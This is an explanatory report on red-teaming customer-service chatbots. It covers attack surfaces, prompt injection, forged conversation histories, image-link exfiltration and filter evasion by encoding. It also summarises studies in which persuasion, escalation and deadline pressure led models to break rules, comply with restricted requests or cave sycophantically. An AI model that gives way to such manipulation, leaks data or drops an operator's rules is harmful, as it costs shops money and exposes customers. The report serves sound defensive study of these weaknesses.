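# Security testing of customer-facing AI chatbots: manipulation, data leaks and retraining

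## The parts of a customer-service chatbot and how each can be attacked

A customer-service chatbot answers customers in ordinary language and, increasingly, acts on their accounts. Current chatbots run on a large language model ("the model"), a program that produces replies by predicting text from all of its input. In security testing, or red teaming, authorised people or programs attack the chatbot by posing as someone who wants another customer's address or a refund they aren't owed, and record whether they get it.

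Many websites use such chatbots, and not only those of shops. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of the public web for 17 ready-made chatbot plugins, of the kind a small business can add to its site. They counted 10,417 websites using them in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including those of local governments and international airports.

Prompt injection, the best-known weakness of these systems, is older than most of the products. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, researchers at the firm Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it that September. The attacks need only plain language, not malicious code, so some experts consider them closer to social engineering (tricking people) than to hacking. How well that comparison fits depends on which part of the chatbot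 an attacker targets.

### One message, from chat window to log

A hypothetical online shop has a chatbot that answers questions using the shop's help pages, looks up orders, changes the email address on an account and issues refunds of up to £50 without staff approval. A customer writes that order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her £18 back.

The customer's message can reach the shop by web chat, email or phone. In web chat, her browser sends the text straight to the shop. An email also includes a subject line, quoted replies and perhaps attachments, while speech recognition converts a phone call to text. In every case, the customer controls the sending end, including the browser.

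Next, the shop has to establish who is writing. At Fanatics Betting and Gaming, an American sports-betting company, the phone app sends the message to a service that validates the customer's token, a digital proof of login, before any model runs. HKU SPACE's *How Fanatics Betting and Gaming built a multi-agent customer support system*, a repost of an Amazon Web Services article, describes the next steps. The message goes through a filter for prompt injection, then through a small classification model that checks for signs of problem gambling and refers serious cases to a person. The main model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, gets the question only after these checks.

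Software always combines the customer's question with other text before passing it to the main model. The combined text, called the context, is everything the model reads when producing a reply. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares the system prompt to the program logic of traditional software. The shop's system prompt might tell the chatbot to be polite, discuss only shop business and allow refunds only for damaged goods.

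The conversation history comes after the system prompt. It has to be stored somewhere because the model retains nothing between messages. Kaya and colleagues found that in 8 of the 17 plugins, the visitor's browser stored the history and sent it back with every message, and nothing at the receiving end checked that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies and, in seven of the eight plugins, add fake system messages. About 8,000 websites used these plugins. The maker of the most popular one moved the history to its own servers by December 2024, two months after the researchers reported the flaw.

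To deal with the cracked lid, the chatbot also needs the returns policy. It gets this through retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the context. The Fanatics system splits its support documents into fixed-length pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question in the same way, then adds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's to the context. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can fill the document store by copying the website's visible text, but their copying tools don't distinguish the shop's own product descriptions from the reviews below them. When Kaya and colleagues picked 100 e-commerce sites at random among users of one plugin, 13 of the chatbots could recount details from customers' reviews.

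The model cannot open the order database itself. It produces a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, and the result is added to the context as text. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), written for Anthropic, advises companies to have these tools call the systems they already run rather than rebuild them. Refunding order 4417 takes two calls, one to look up the order and one to issue the refund. Before the money is paid, ordinary code should run an authorisation check, which tests whether this person may see this record or take this action. Here it should confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund is under £50. If the £50 limit is written only in the system prompt, nothing enforces it except the model's tendency to follow that prompt.

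The lookup can also leak data. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical shop whose order system returns more than the web page shows, including session identifiers and internal customer numbers. The chatbot has these fields in its context, and a customer who asks for the "technical details" of an order may get them.

The reply then appears on the screen, often as something other than prose. In the design that Shazal and Koen recommend, the model requests a row of product cards through another tool call, the server checks the request and the browser draws the cards. Browsers also fetch content automatically, which attackers can use to extract data. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, hidden instructions on a web page cause a model to put an image in its reply. The image's address points to the attacker's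 server and contains the private conversation, so the browser sends the conversation to the attacker when it loads the image. Moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

The company still has the conversation after the customer closes the window. At Fanatics, a second model grades every completed conversation, staff review the grades daily, and engineers replay real conversations when they test changes. Some shops also keep a long-term memory. Shazal and Koen describe a separate process that picks out facts worth keeping, such as a nut allergy, and writes them to a database for the customer's next visit.

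### One stream of text

The system prompt, the returns policy, the order record and the customer's complaint all reach the model as one sequence of text. An early version of Anthropic's developer guide *Customer support agent* has developers join instructions, reference material and sample conversations into a single string. The model does not execute the instructions in that string the way a computer executes a line of code.

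A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's entry separately. For an order search on the shop's website, the programmer can write the command with a gap for the order number. The database then treats whatever the customer enters as a value to compare against, even if it looks exactly like a command. Programmers call this a parameterised query. If the programmer instead pastes the entry into the command itself, a customer can type a fragment that changes what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands, and parameterised queries prevent it completely.

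*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such cure exists for language models. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and all the earlier text affects that prediction, whoever wrote it. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, which may work. The article calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program with powers that the person talking to it lacks, such as the shop's chatbot, which can issue refunds that the customer cannot.

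Singh and colleagues class prompt injection as a modern form of SQL injection and related attacks, a comparison that David C calls dangerous. They agree that text supplied as data ends up working as an instruction, but disagree about what to conclude from the comparison. A web developer who takes it literally will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and nobody has found one.

Message roles separate instructions from data less reliably than a parameterised query does. Model providers label each message with a role (system, user, assistant for the chatbot's own replies, tool for results) and train their models to give system messages the most authority. Kaya and colleagues attacked 11 commercial models in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Injected text got them to do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 0–25% of cases when the plugin kept the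 roles apart and in 25–100% when it did not. The labels help, but models learn this separation in training, and its strength varies from model to model.

### Three attackers and what they want

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker by what each can reach. A shop needs to consider only three of them.

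The customer can send messages and read replies, but usually doesn't know the system prompt or the inner workings of the model. She may have a genuine account and order. She can try again as often as the shop allows.

An outsider can attack the chatbot without opening the chat, by planting text in a product review, support ticket or web page that the chatbot later reads. The attack then takes effect in someone else's conversation, typically that of an honest customer asking about the product.

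An insider or supplier already has access. The insider might be an employee who can read logs and edit the system prompt, and the supplier might be the company that makes the plugin. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that one attacker can take on several roles in turn, starting as an ordinary user and later planting a page for the chatbot to find.

| Part of the shop's chatbot | What an attacker might want from it | Who is best placed |
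|---|---|---|
| Channel | To pass as another customer; to flood the shop with costly requests | Customer |
| Session and login | Somebody else's session, and with it their orders | Customer, insider |
| System prompt | The refund rules, the list of tools, any password a developer left there | Customer; an insider can rewrite it |
| Conversation history | A false record of what the chatbot has already agreed to | Customer |
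| Help pages and retrieval | Wrong answers for other customers; passages meant for staff | Outsider, insider |
| Model | Free computing at the shop's expense; offensive text under the shop's name | Customer; a supplier can tamper with the model |
| Tools | Refunds, order details, control of an account | Customer, outsider |
| Displayed reply | A link or image that carries data away | Outsider |
| Logs and memory | Many customers' details at once; a planted "fact" that lasts | Insider, customer |

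The shop's tool for changing email addresses is probably worth more to a thief than its refund tool. Refunds are capped at £50, but password-reset links go to the email address on the account, so a thief who changes that address can take over the whole account.

### Names for the attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content the model reads, such as a product review. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. The two overlap, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by who trusts whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the company that made the model. Injection also involves a third party, the business that built the chatbot, and the instruction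 can be harmless in itself. No model provider would object to a request for a short Python program, for example, but the shop running the chatbot pays for the answer.

System-prompt extraction means recovering the chatbot's hidden instructions from its replies, word for word or in substance. Data leakage means disclosing customer or company records to someone with no right to them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang insist on asking where the leaked data was stored, because a fix for one location does not protect another. For example, strict access rules on the document store will not protect a password that a developer wrote into the system prompt.

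A chatbot that is vulnerable to one of these attacks may resist the others. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) state as a matter of definition that injection or jailbreaking can aid extraction, but that success at one does not establish success at another. Experiments by Kaya and colleagues (2025) support this. They built a simulated sales chatbot with a real bottle maker's product pages and ran each of three attacks 30 times, ten times under each of three system prompts. When attacked only with text that a visitor could type, Claude 3.5 Haiku never disclosed its system prompt or wrote off-topic code, but it sent the attacker's link to a company-wide staff channel in all 30 runs. When attacked through forged chatbot replies, GPT-4.1 disclosed its system prompt in all 30 runs but never wrote the code.

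For each attack, the team drafted five wordings and used the one that did best in trials on some of the models. They later tried two other types of prompt and got consistent results. Both models are old, so we can infer little from the rates about a chatbot of late 2026. Still, a tester who had tried only to extract Haiku's system prompt would have reported no problems.

### Abused, retrained, hacked

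People say a chatbot was "hacked" when they mean quite different things. Suppose a customer persuades the model in a shop's chatbot to refund £50 for a lamp that was never broken, and every piece of software does what its programmers intended. She has abused the chatbot for her own benefit, but it remains unchanged for the next customer.

Someone could also alter the returns policy in the document store so that the chatbot refunds anybody who asks. People loosely call a lasting change like this retraining, but the usual term is poisoning, which means planting material in training data, a knowledge base or a stored memory so that later behaviour changes. Only poisoned training data changes the model itself. An ordinary chat does not retrain the model while it is going on. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, most only look things up in the site's content, but one used copied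 website text for further training.

The attacker may instead have bypassed the chatbot, having found that the refund system answers requests from anyone, logged in or not. This is ordinary hacking through a software flaw, and real chatbots have such flaws. One chatbot plugin, used on more than 130 sites in August 2024, sent the shop's secret OpenAI key to every visitor's browser, where anyone could copy it and run up charges on the shop's account.

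Actual attacks combine software flaws with manipulation of the model. Forging the conversation history, for example, requires software that fails to check what the browser sends, but the forged messages then influence the model's next reply just as a typed lie would.

### OWASP's ten risks

Most testers start from the Top 10 for language-model applications, a list published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of software risks. OWASP (2026) published the third edition in August 2026. The order below follows SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the earlier ranks come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti. The shop examples are illustrations.

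| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A review steers the chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool accepts any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The chatbot plugin arrives with a back door |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | A false returns policy enters the document store |
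| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A script runs up the bill for the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The chatbot invents a guarantee |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | The system prompt or tool descriptions get out |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A shared document store returns another company's pages |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The browser runs code that came in a reply |

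The eighth entry used to cover only system prompts, but it now covers everything the model reads that the customer is not supposed to see.

For this edition, OWASP checked its members' votes against a record of actual incidents for the first time. According to Invicti, the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if the databases missed most cases. For example, a case where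 a customer manipulates a shop's chatbot into giving away £50 is unlikely to appear in a register of software vulnerabilities. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

Singh and colleagues compared the 2025 edition of the list with a standard catalogue of ordinary software weaknesses and found counterparts for nine of the ten risks, all except misinformation. Excessive agency, for example, corresponds to a missing authorisation check. These matches are evidence against treating the whole subject as a branch of psychology, but they are based on resemblance, and David C warns developers not to rely on the resemblance in the case of prompt injection.

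## Persuading the chatbot through conversation

Some experts, including Peter Garraghan, founder of the red-teaming company Mindgard, see attacks on chatbots as closer to manipulating people than to hacking. In *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives*, published by The Verge in May, Hart (2026) reports that Garraghan considers the attack surface of AI models psychological as well as technical. Garraghan likens an attack to an interrogation, in which the attacker tries a little doubt, pressure, praise or criticism and learns which works on a particular model. Mindgard says it manipulated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, since replaced as the default model, into producing dangerous material.

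Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, made a similar comparison in June, after hijackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. He told Krebs on Security (2026) that such chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. In the hijackers' video, though, the attacker uses little or no persuasion and simply tells the chatbot to link a new email address to the account.

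The idea predates both remarks. In *Unveiling the Dark Side of GenAI*, Blythe, Breen and Iqbal (2025) had already analysed a public password-guessing game from 2023 in terms of authority, reciprocity and self-perception. The boldest version of the claim comes from the social scientists Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), who call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical" in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*.

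Nobody disputes that attackers use ordinary conversation to manipulate chatbots. It is much less obvious that psychologists' findings about persuading people predict what will work on a model, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Why a model gives way to talk

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) summarises the stages in which developers train a model. The model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and finally adjust it to give the replies that people prefer. The model learns to refuse during this training. Roughly speaking, it refuses when a refusal is the most likely continuation of the context, so an attacker can succeed by adding text that makes a different continuation more likely.

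A customer of the online shop might claim to be its regional manager and say she has approved her own refund. In written text, titles and credentials often come just before somebody agrees or obeys, and Meincke and colleagues suggest that such cues make the model more likely to agree. A human assistant could call head office to check, but the model has only its context, where a false claim looks the same as a true one unless software supplies a record to compare it with.

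A customer can change which reply fits by inventing a role or situation. They might ask the chatbot to play a careless employee, or describe a training exercise in which reading out the refund rules would be normal. Most requests to play a part are harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions will usually go along with them, and it will then tend to give the careless replies that a careless character would. Research surveyed in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) suggests another reason why this works. Models appear to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and rephrasing a request can remove the refusal while the content stays the same.

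Flattery probably works on a chatbot because of both the text the model was trained on and its later adjustment using people's ratings. Compliments often precede favours in written dialogue, and people who rate a model's replies tend to prefer agreement. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) links that preference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer or endorse the user's position once the user pushes back.

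Appeals to consistency work on people because people like to stand by what they have said. They work on a chatbot through the conversation history, where a reply that granted a small exception serves as a pattern for the next reply. This happens even if the chatbot didn't write the earlier reply, which is why the forged chatbot messages that Kaya and colleagues placed in conversation histories were so useful to an attacker.

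Gradual escalation extends the same tactic over many turns. The attacker begins with a harmless request and asks for slightly more each time, so each new request resembles one the model has already granted. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of them.

### Seven principles of persuasion

Researchers began systematically testing persuasion on models before the current generation of models existed. Jordan reports that Zeng and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of forty persuasion techniques in 2024 and found that using them to reword forbidden requests made attacks succeed more often.

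For their 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues used a shorter and better-known list by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. It groups persuasion tactics under seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. For each principle, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. In the authority pair, the user says that somebody has promised the model will help. That person is a famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and a man who knows nothing about AI in the control.

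Researchers tested persuasive and control prompts on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They used two requests that the model often refused, which were to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran each combination of request, persuasion principle and prompt type 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in all, and used a language model to judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied. It complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

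The 2026 study repeated the design on three later models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three had reasoning switched on, so they worked through each request before replying. The requests concerned six regulated substances, and the study ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

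| Principle | What the persuasive version added | GPT-4o mini, insult (2025) | GPT-4o mini, lidocaine (2025) | Three models, six substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A milder request, already granted | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
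| Reciprocity | A bigger favour to the model | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | News that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

Within each pair, the first figure is compliance with the control prompt and the second is compliance with the persuasive one.

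The control prompts contain no persuasion, but their results differ far more than one would expect. GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 0.7% of conversations with the control for commitment and 99.9% with the control for liking. Supposedly neutral differences in wording therefore changed this model's compliance about as much as the most successful principle did. With so few wordings for each principle, nobody can tell how much of the authority effect comes from authority and how much from the particular sentence. Meincke and colleagues warn against using either set of results to rank the principles.

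The 2025 result also weakened when the team varied the experiment. When they added three insults and two drugs, the average gain fell from 39 percentage points to 28, and commitment was the only technique that consistently stayed among the most effective. In a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model of the same family, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the others, the model was already complying or refusing almost every time, which left no room to measure an effect.

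The 2026 study is harder to dismiss because compliance rose in all 21 combinations of three models and seven persuasion principles, significantly in 19. The largest reported jump came from changing only who made the request. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from an unknown woman and 66% of the time when it came from "your sister".

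Still, the team chose substances that the models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained. That choice partly accounts for the 35% baseline, and the study doesn't show whether persuasion works on requests that a model always refuses. Borderline cases are a bigger risk for a shop anyway, because safety training covers drug synthesis but is unlikely to cover whether a lamp with a scratched base counts as damaged.

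### A company rule under pressure

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested a rule that existed only in the system prompt, which makes it closer to a shop's refund policy. They set up each of twelve models as a company's purchasing chatbot and had an employee ask it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The system prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, and suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as those without. The employee then applied one of nine kinds of pressure, such as setting a tight deadline, claiming managerial approval or simply asserting the right to decide. The researchers ran each condition 25 times.

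Deadline pressure was the most effective tactic for steering models away from certified suppliers. When the system prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, no model under deadline pressure chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. With the employee's flat assertion instead, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still chose one 67% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash 12%.

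The deadline explains more of those failures in some models than in others. Without any pressure, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash had followed this version of the rule at least 84% of the time, so the deadline made a working rule fail. But xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had followed it only 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10%, so the deadline could add few failures. These two models needed a clearer rule even without pressure. When the system prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, both followed the rule every time.

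Okamoto and colleagues suggest that an outright claim of power triggers a refusal because it looks like a challenge, whereas models treat a deadline as a normal part of business. That seems plausible, and it makes the tactic hard for a shop to guard against. Honest customers have deadlines too, and a chatbot that became suspicious whenever someone mentioned a birthday or wedding would be useless.

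The team also tried a firmer system prompt, which told the chatbot to obey all laws and regulations whatever the user asked. This raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over the nine tactics at the two weakest levels of enforcement. Against the deadline, with the same small fine, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered to 100% compliance, while Grok reached 12%.

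A claim of authority may also be more effective in a document than in a chat message. In one experiment from *HireWatch* (2026), models chose job-interview questions with a simulated company memo in their context that instructed them to ask unlawful ones. Allowing more reasoning made the Gemini and Qwen models more likely to follow the memo. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes refused the task and explained that the policy would break federal employment law. An attacker could plant a similar memo in a help page that a shop's chatbot reads, without taking part in the chat.

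### Tactics that backfire

In August 2026, Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique on models. In this technique, someone makes a request so large that the other person refuses, then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. Decades of evidence support its use on people, and in the original 1975 field experiment it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. If models responded to persuasion as people do, it should work on most of them.

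Jordan wrote 60 questions that each asked for one negative opinion about a type of real institution. Jordan asked each of nine models every question ten times on its own and ten times after the model had refused an exaggerated version of the question. Two models from other companies graded each reply, and Jordan counted only replies that both graders judged compliant.

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing a larger request |
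|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Retreating to a smaller request made four Anthropic models more willing to comply, made no clear difference on two models and made the remaining three less willing. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally willing when asked directly, but the same sequence made Opus 5 more willing and Gemini less. A tester who had tried the tactic only on Gemini would have concluded that it doesn't work.

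One part of the effect seen in people also appeared in the models. All nine complied with the smaller request more often after refusing a request on the same subject than after refusing one on an unrelated subject. Jordan's explanation is that a model tends to continue the policy in its last reply. A model that has declined to rank every institution of some kind can offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but if it has declined to write a harmful document, the refusal also covers a shorter version.

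That fits the results for requests from public safety benchmarks, most of which ask for something usable, such as instructions or code. On these requests, the tactic produced no significant gain on any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. When Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable material rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. In these tests, the kind of material requested affected compliance more than the conversation leading up to the request.

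Yang and colleagues found even less benefit in clever wording. They put 200 questions to eight models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. After each first answer, the user pushed a wrong answer or a contestable opinion for three more turns, either by just repeating it or by adding a false appeal to authority or popularity, or an emotional plea. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with false appeals and 13.2% with emotional pleas.

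Whether the model could check the claim made far more difference. Models gave in on simple facts in 1.3% of conversations and on logic puzzles that took many steps to verify in 29.7%. On personal choices, where no answer is correct, they endorsed what the user wanted in 77.0%. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave in on a puzzle.

These experiments measured agreement rather than rule-breaking and used no system prompt, so the percentages don't transfer to a shop's chatbot. The point about checking probably still applies. Reasoning protected the models from a wrong answer when they could check it for themselves. It is unlikely to protect a chatbot from a customer who says that a colleague on the phone promised her a refund, because reasoning can't reveal what the colleague said. The shop would have to give the model the record of the call.

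### Pressure over many turns

Jordan cites two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which gradual escalation from innocent to harmful requests succeeded against older models 84% to 94% of the time on average. The commitment pairs in the table of principles are the shortest possible version of this escalation, with one easy request before the real one, and they produced the largest gain in both years.

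Whether an easy opening request helps the attacker depends on the kind of request. Jordan also tried opening with a harmless factual question on the same topic. Every model answered it, but compliance with the later request fell on all nine, and on GPT-5 mini it fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. In the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, which included the same version of GPT-5 mini, opening with a request for a related but less restricted substance raised the share of replies that weren't refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. The two experiments used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attacker needs an earlier reply that sets a precedent for the next, and that pleasant conversation alone is not enough.

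An early refusal may also make a chatbot more likely to keep refusing. In a 2025 study that Jordan cites, attacks over several turns succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in 6.6% of those that opened with a refusal. The gap does not prove that the refusal caused the later resistance, because the requests refused early may have been the worst ones. An attacker would still do well to assume that it did and start a new conversation.

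Simply insisting is a weaker tactic than escalating because the request never changes. For *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent fixed four-message conversations to 60 models between June and September 2026. In one, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day that never happened and eventually says that their job depends on it. In another, the user wants five fake customer reviews to post on Google. Parikh ran each conversation twice on every model and counted a model as folding if it gave way at any point.

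Of the models that wrote the fake sick note, 94% did so in their first reply, before the user had applied any real pressure. For the fake reviews, the figure was 79%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Of the concessions that remained at the end of their conversations, 84.0% first appeared after the first push and only 6.6% after the third. A model that refuses the first demand will usually keep refusing when the demand is repeated.

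Parikh also found that newer models tended to fold less often. Across the 60 models, the rank correlation between release date and the rate of folding was −0.67 on the first three conversations (−1 would mean that every newer model folded less often than every older one). Newer models are also more capable, and the data can't separate the effect of release date from that of capability.

Results also differed by company. In six further conversations, Anthropic's models gave in 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. Much of the gap came from one conversation, in which a student about to leave nursing school for an online shop asks the model to be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave in there in both runs, typically by apologising for their earlier warnings, and seven of the nine gave in only there. Many people would consider that response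 kind, and it is weak evidence of whether those models would bend a shop's refund rules.

### A public contest to extract a password

The most-quoted evidence that anyone can manipulate a chatbot comes from a game that the training company Immersive Labs ran between June and September 2023. It invited the public to get a secret password out of a chatbot, which the company had built with ChatGPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *Immersive Labs Study Reveals AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability in Bots*. The game had ten levels. The chatbot had no protection on the first, an instruction to keep the password secret on the second, and a fuller system prompt on the third. From the fourth level onwards, filters also checked the messages. The filters looked for the password in the reply, including in encoded or split-up forms, and one sent the reply back to the model to see whether the model could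 guess the password from it.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that 88% of participants got the password on at least one level and 17% on all ten. The 88% figure is not very informative, because it could include anyone who asked a direct question on the unprotected first level. The 17% figure conflicts with the later version of Immersive Labs' own report, in which Blythe and colleagues write that 568 of 34,555 participants, or 1.6%, finished every level. Immersive Labs said in a press release that all 34,555 had completed the challenge, which cannot be right if only 568 did. The count of 568 is the most specific of the three completion figures and the most believable. If it is correct, participants rarely beat every defence, even against a 2023 chatbot.

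Blythe and colleagues conclude that people without security training can exploit such systems, and the results from the early levels support this. Their psychological reading of the game is less convincing. Of the twelve techniques they found players used most, asking for a hint ranked first, and role play, the one closest to a confidence trick, ranked tenth. Players also asked for the password backwards, in emoji or in code. On the sixth level, the three most common techniques were encoding the password, reversing it, and adding or replacing characters. These techniques can get a word past a filter that searches for it. About nine in ten messages were neutral in tone, and Blythe and colleagues themselves say that people generally treated the chatbot as a machine.

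The ranking also reflects how often players tried each technique, not how often it worked, so role play may have been rare but effective.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The comparison accurately describes what attackers need. They can work in plain English with no knowledge of software, and several tactics from psychology textbooks made models from three competing companies more likely to comply. A tester who knows how fraudsters talk to call-centre staff will already have good ideas for attacks to try.

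Research on human persuasion is a much less dependable guide to which tactic will work on a chatbot. The door-in-the-face technique had opposite effects on models that responded similarly to direct requests, and fallacies did slightly worse than plain repetition. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues also noted that their effects were about ten times larger than is typical in experiments on people. Making a milder request first took GPT-4o mini from almost never explaining how to synthesize lidocaine to always doing so.

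Some attacks have no equivalent against people. Meincke and colleagues mention jailbreaks that consist of token sequences, which can look like gibberish to a person. Such a sequence may make a model comply because of how training happened to shape its calculations, so theories of persuasion wouldn't help anyone find it. The encoded passwords in the Immersive Labs game are a milder case. A chatbot that refuses to reveal a password may still give it backwards, which a receptionist who had refused would not do.

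Clerks and chatbots differ even more in how they respond to repeated attempts. A clerk will come to distrust a fraudster who calls fifty times with fifty stories, but a model without added memory is as easy to persuade on the fifty-first attempt as on the first. This is why Meincke and colleagues could run each of their prompts hundreds of times. It also makes persuasion less necessary, because an attacker who keeps repeating a request that occasionally works without persuasion will eventually succeed. The shop can notice the repeated attempts only if other software counts them.

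Cialdini's principles explain human behaviour through motives such as the wish to appear consistent or the discomfort of owing a favour. Compliance figures don't show that a model has such motives, and Meincke and colleagues say only that it behaves "as if" it were human. In their 2026 study, some models did recognise a tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. But in Jordan's main experiment, none of the 5,400 replies that followed a refused larger request mentioned persuasion, even on the models where the tactic backfired. The replies therefore give no evidence that those models resisted because they recognised the tactic.

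For a shop, how quickly models change matters more than the uncertainty about feelings. Human weaknesses change so little that a lesson from 1975 still applies, but a supplier can replace or retrain a model overnight. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's experiment ran under names that do not specify a fixed version, so the results describe them as they were in August 2026. A shop that had tested its chatbot against flattery would have to test it again after an update.

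Persuasion also achieves less with a chatbot than with a clerk. A fraudster who persuades a clerk can exploit everything the clerk is able to do, including overriding the till. Persuading the shop's model produces only a tool call, and a proper authorisation check will return the same result whatever story the fraudster told.

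## Off-task use, discounts and promises

An authorisation check can stop a refund, but it doesn't stop someone who only wants text from the chatbot. A person who asks the online shop's chatbot for a Python program, or for a rude poem to post online, has it as soon as the reply appears. Promises are less clear-cut, because a promised discount moves no money by itself, but the customer may later ask the shop to honour it. None of this involves stealing data, and the people harmed are different in each case.

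| Abuse or failure | What it costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a free general-purpose model | Computing | The shop, or its supplier if the contract has a flat price |
| A refund or discount outside policy | The money given away | The shop, and other customers if it raises prices or tightens its rules |
| A false promise to an honest customer | Whatever the customer spent because of it | The customer, unless the shop compensates them |
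| An offensive reply | Reputation and staff time | The shop |
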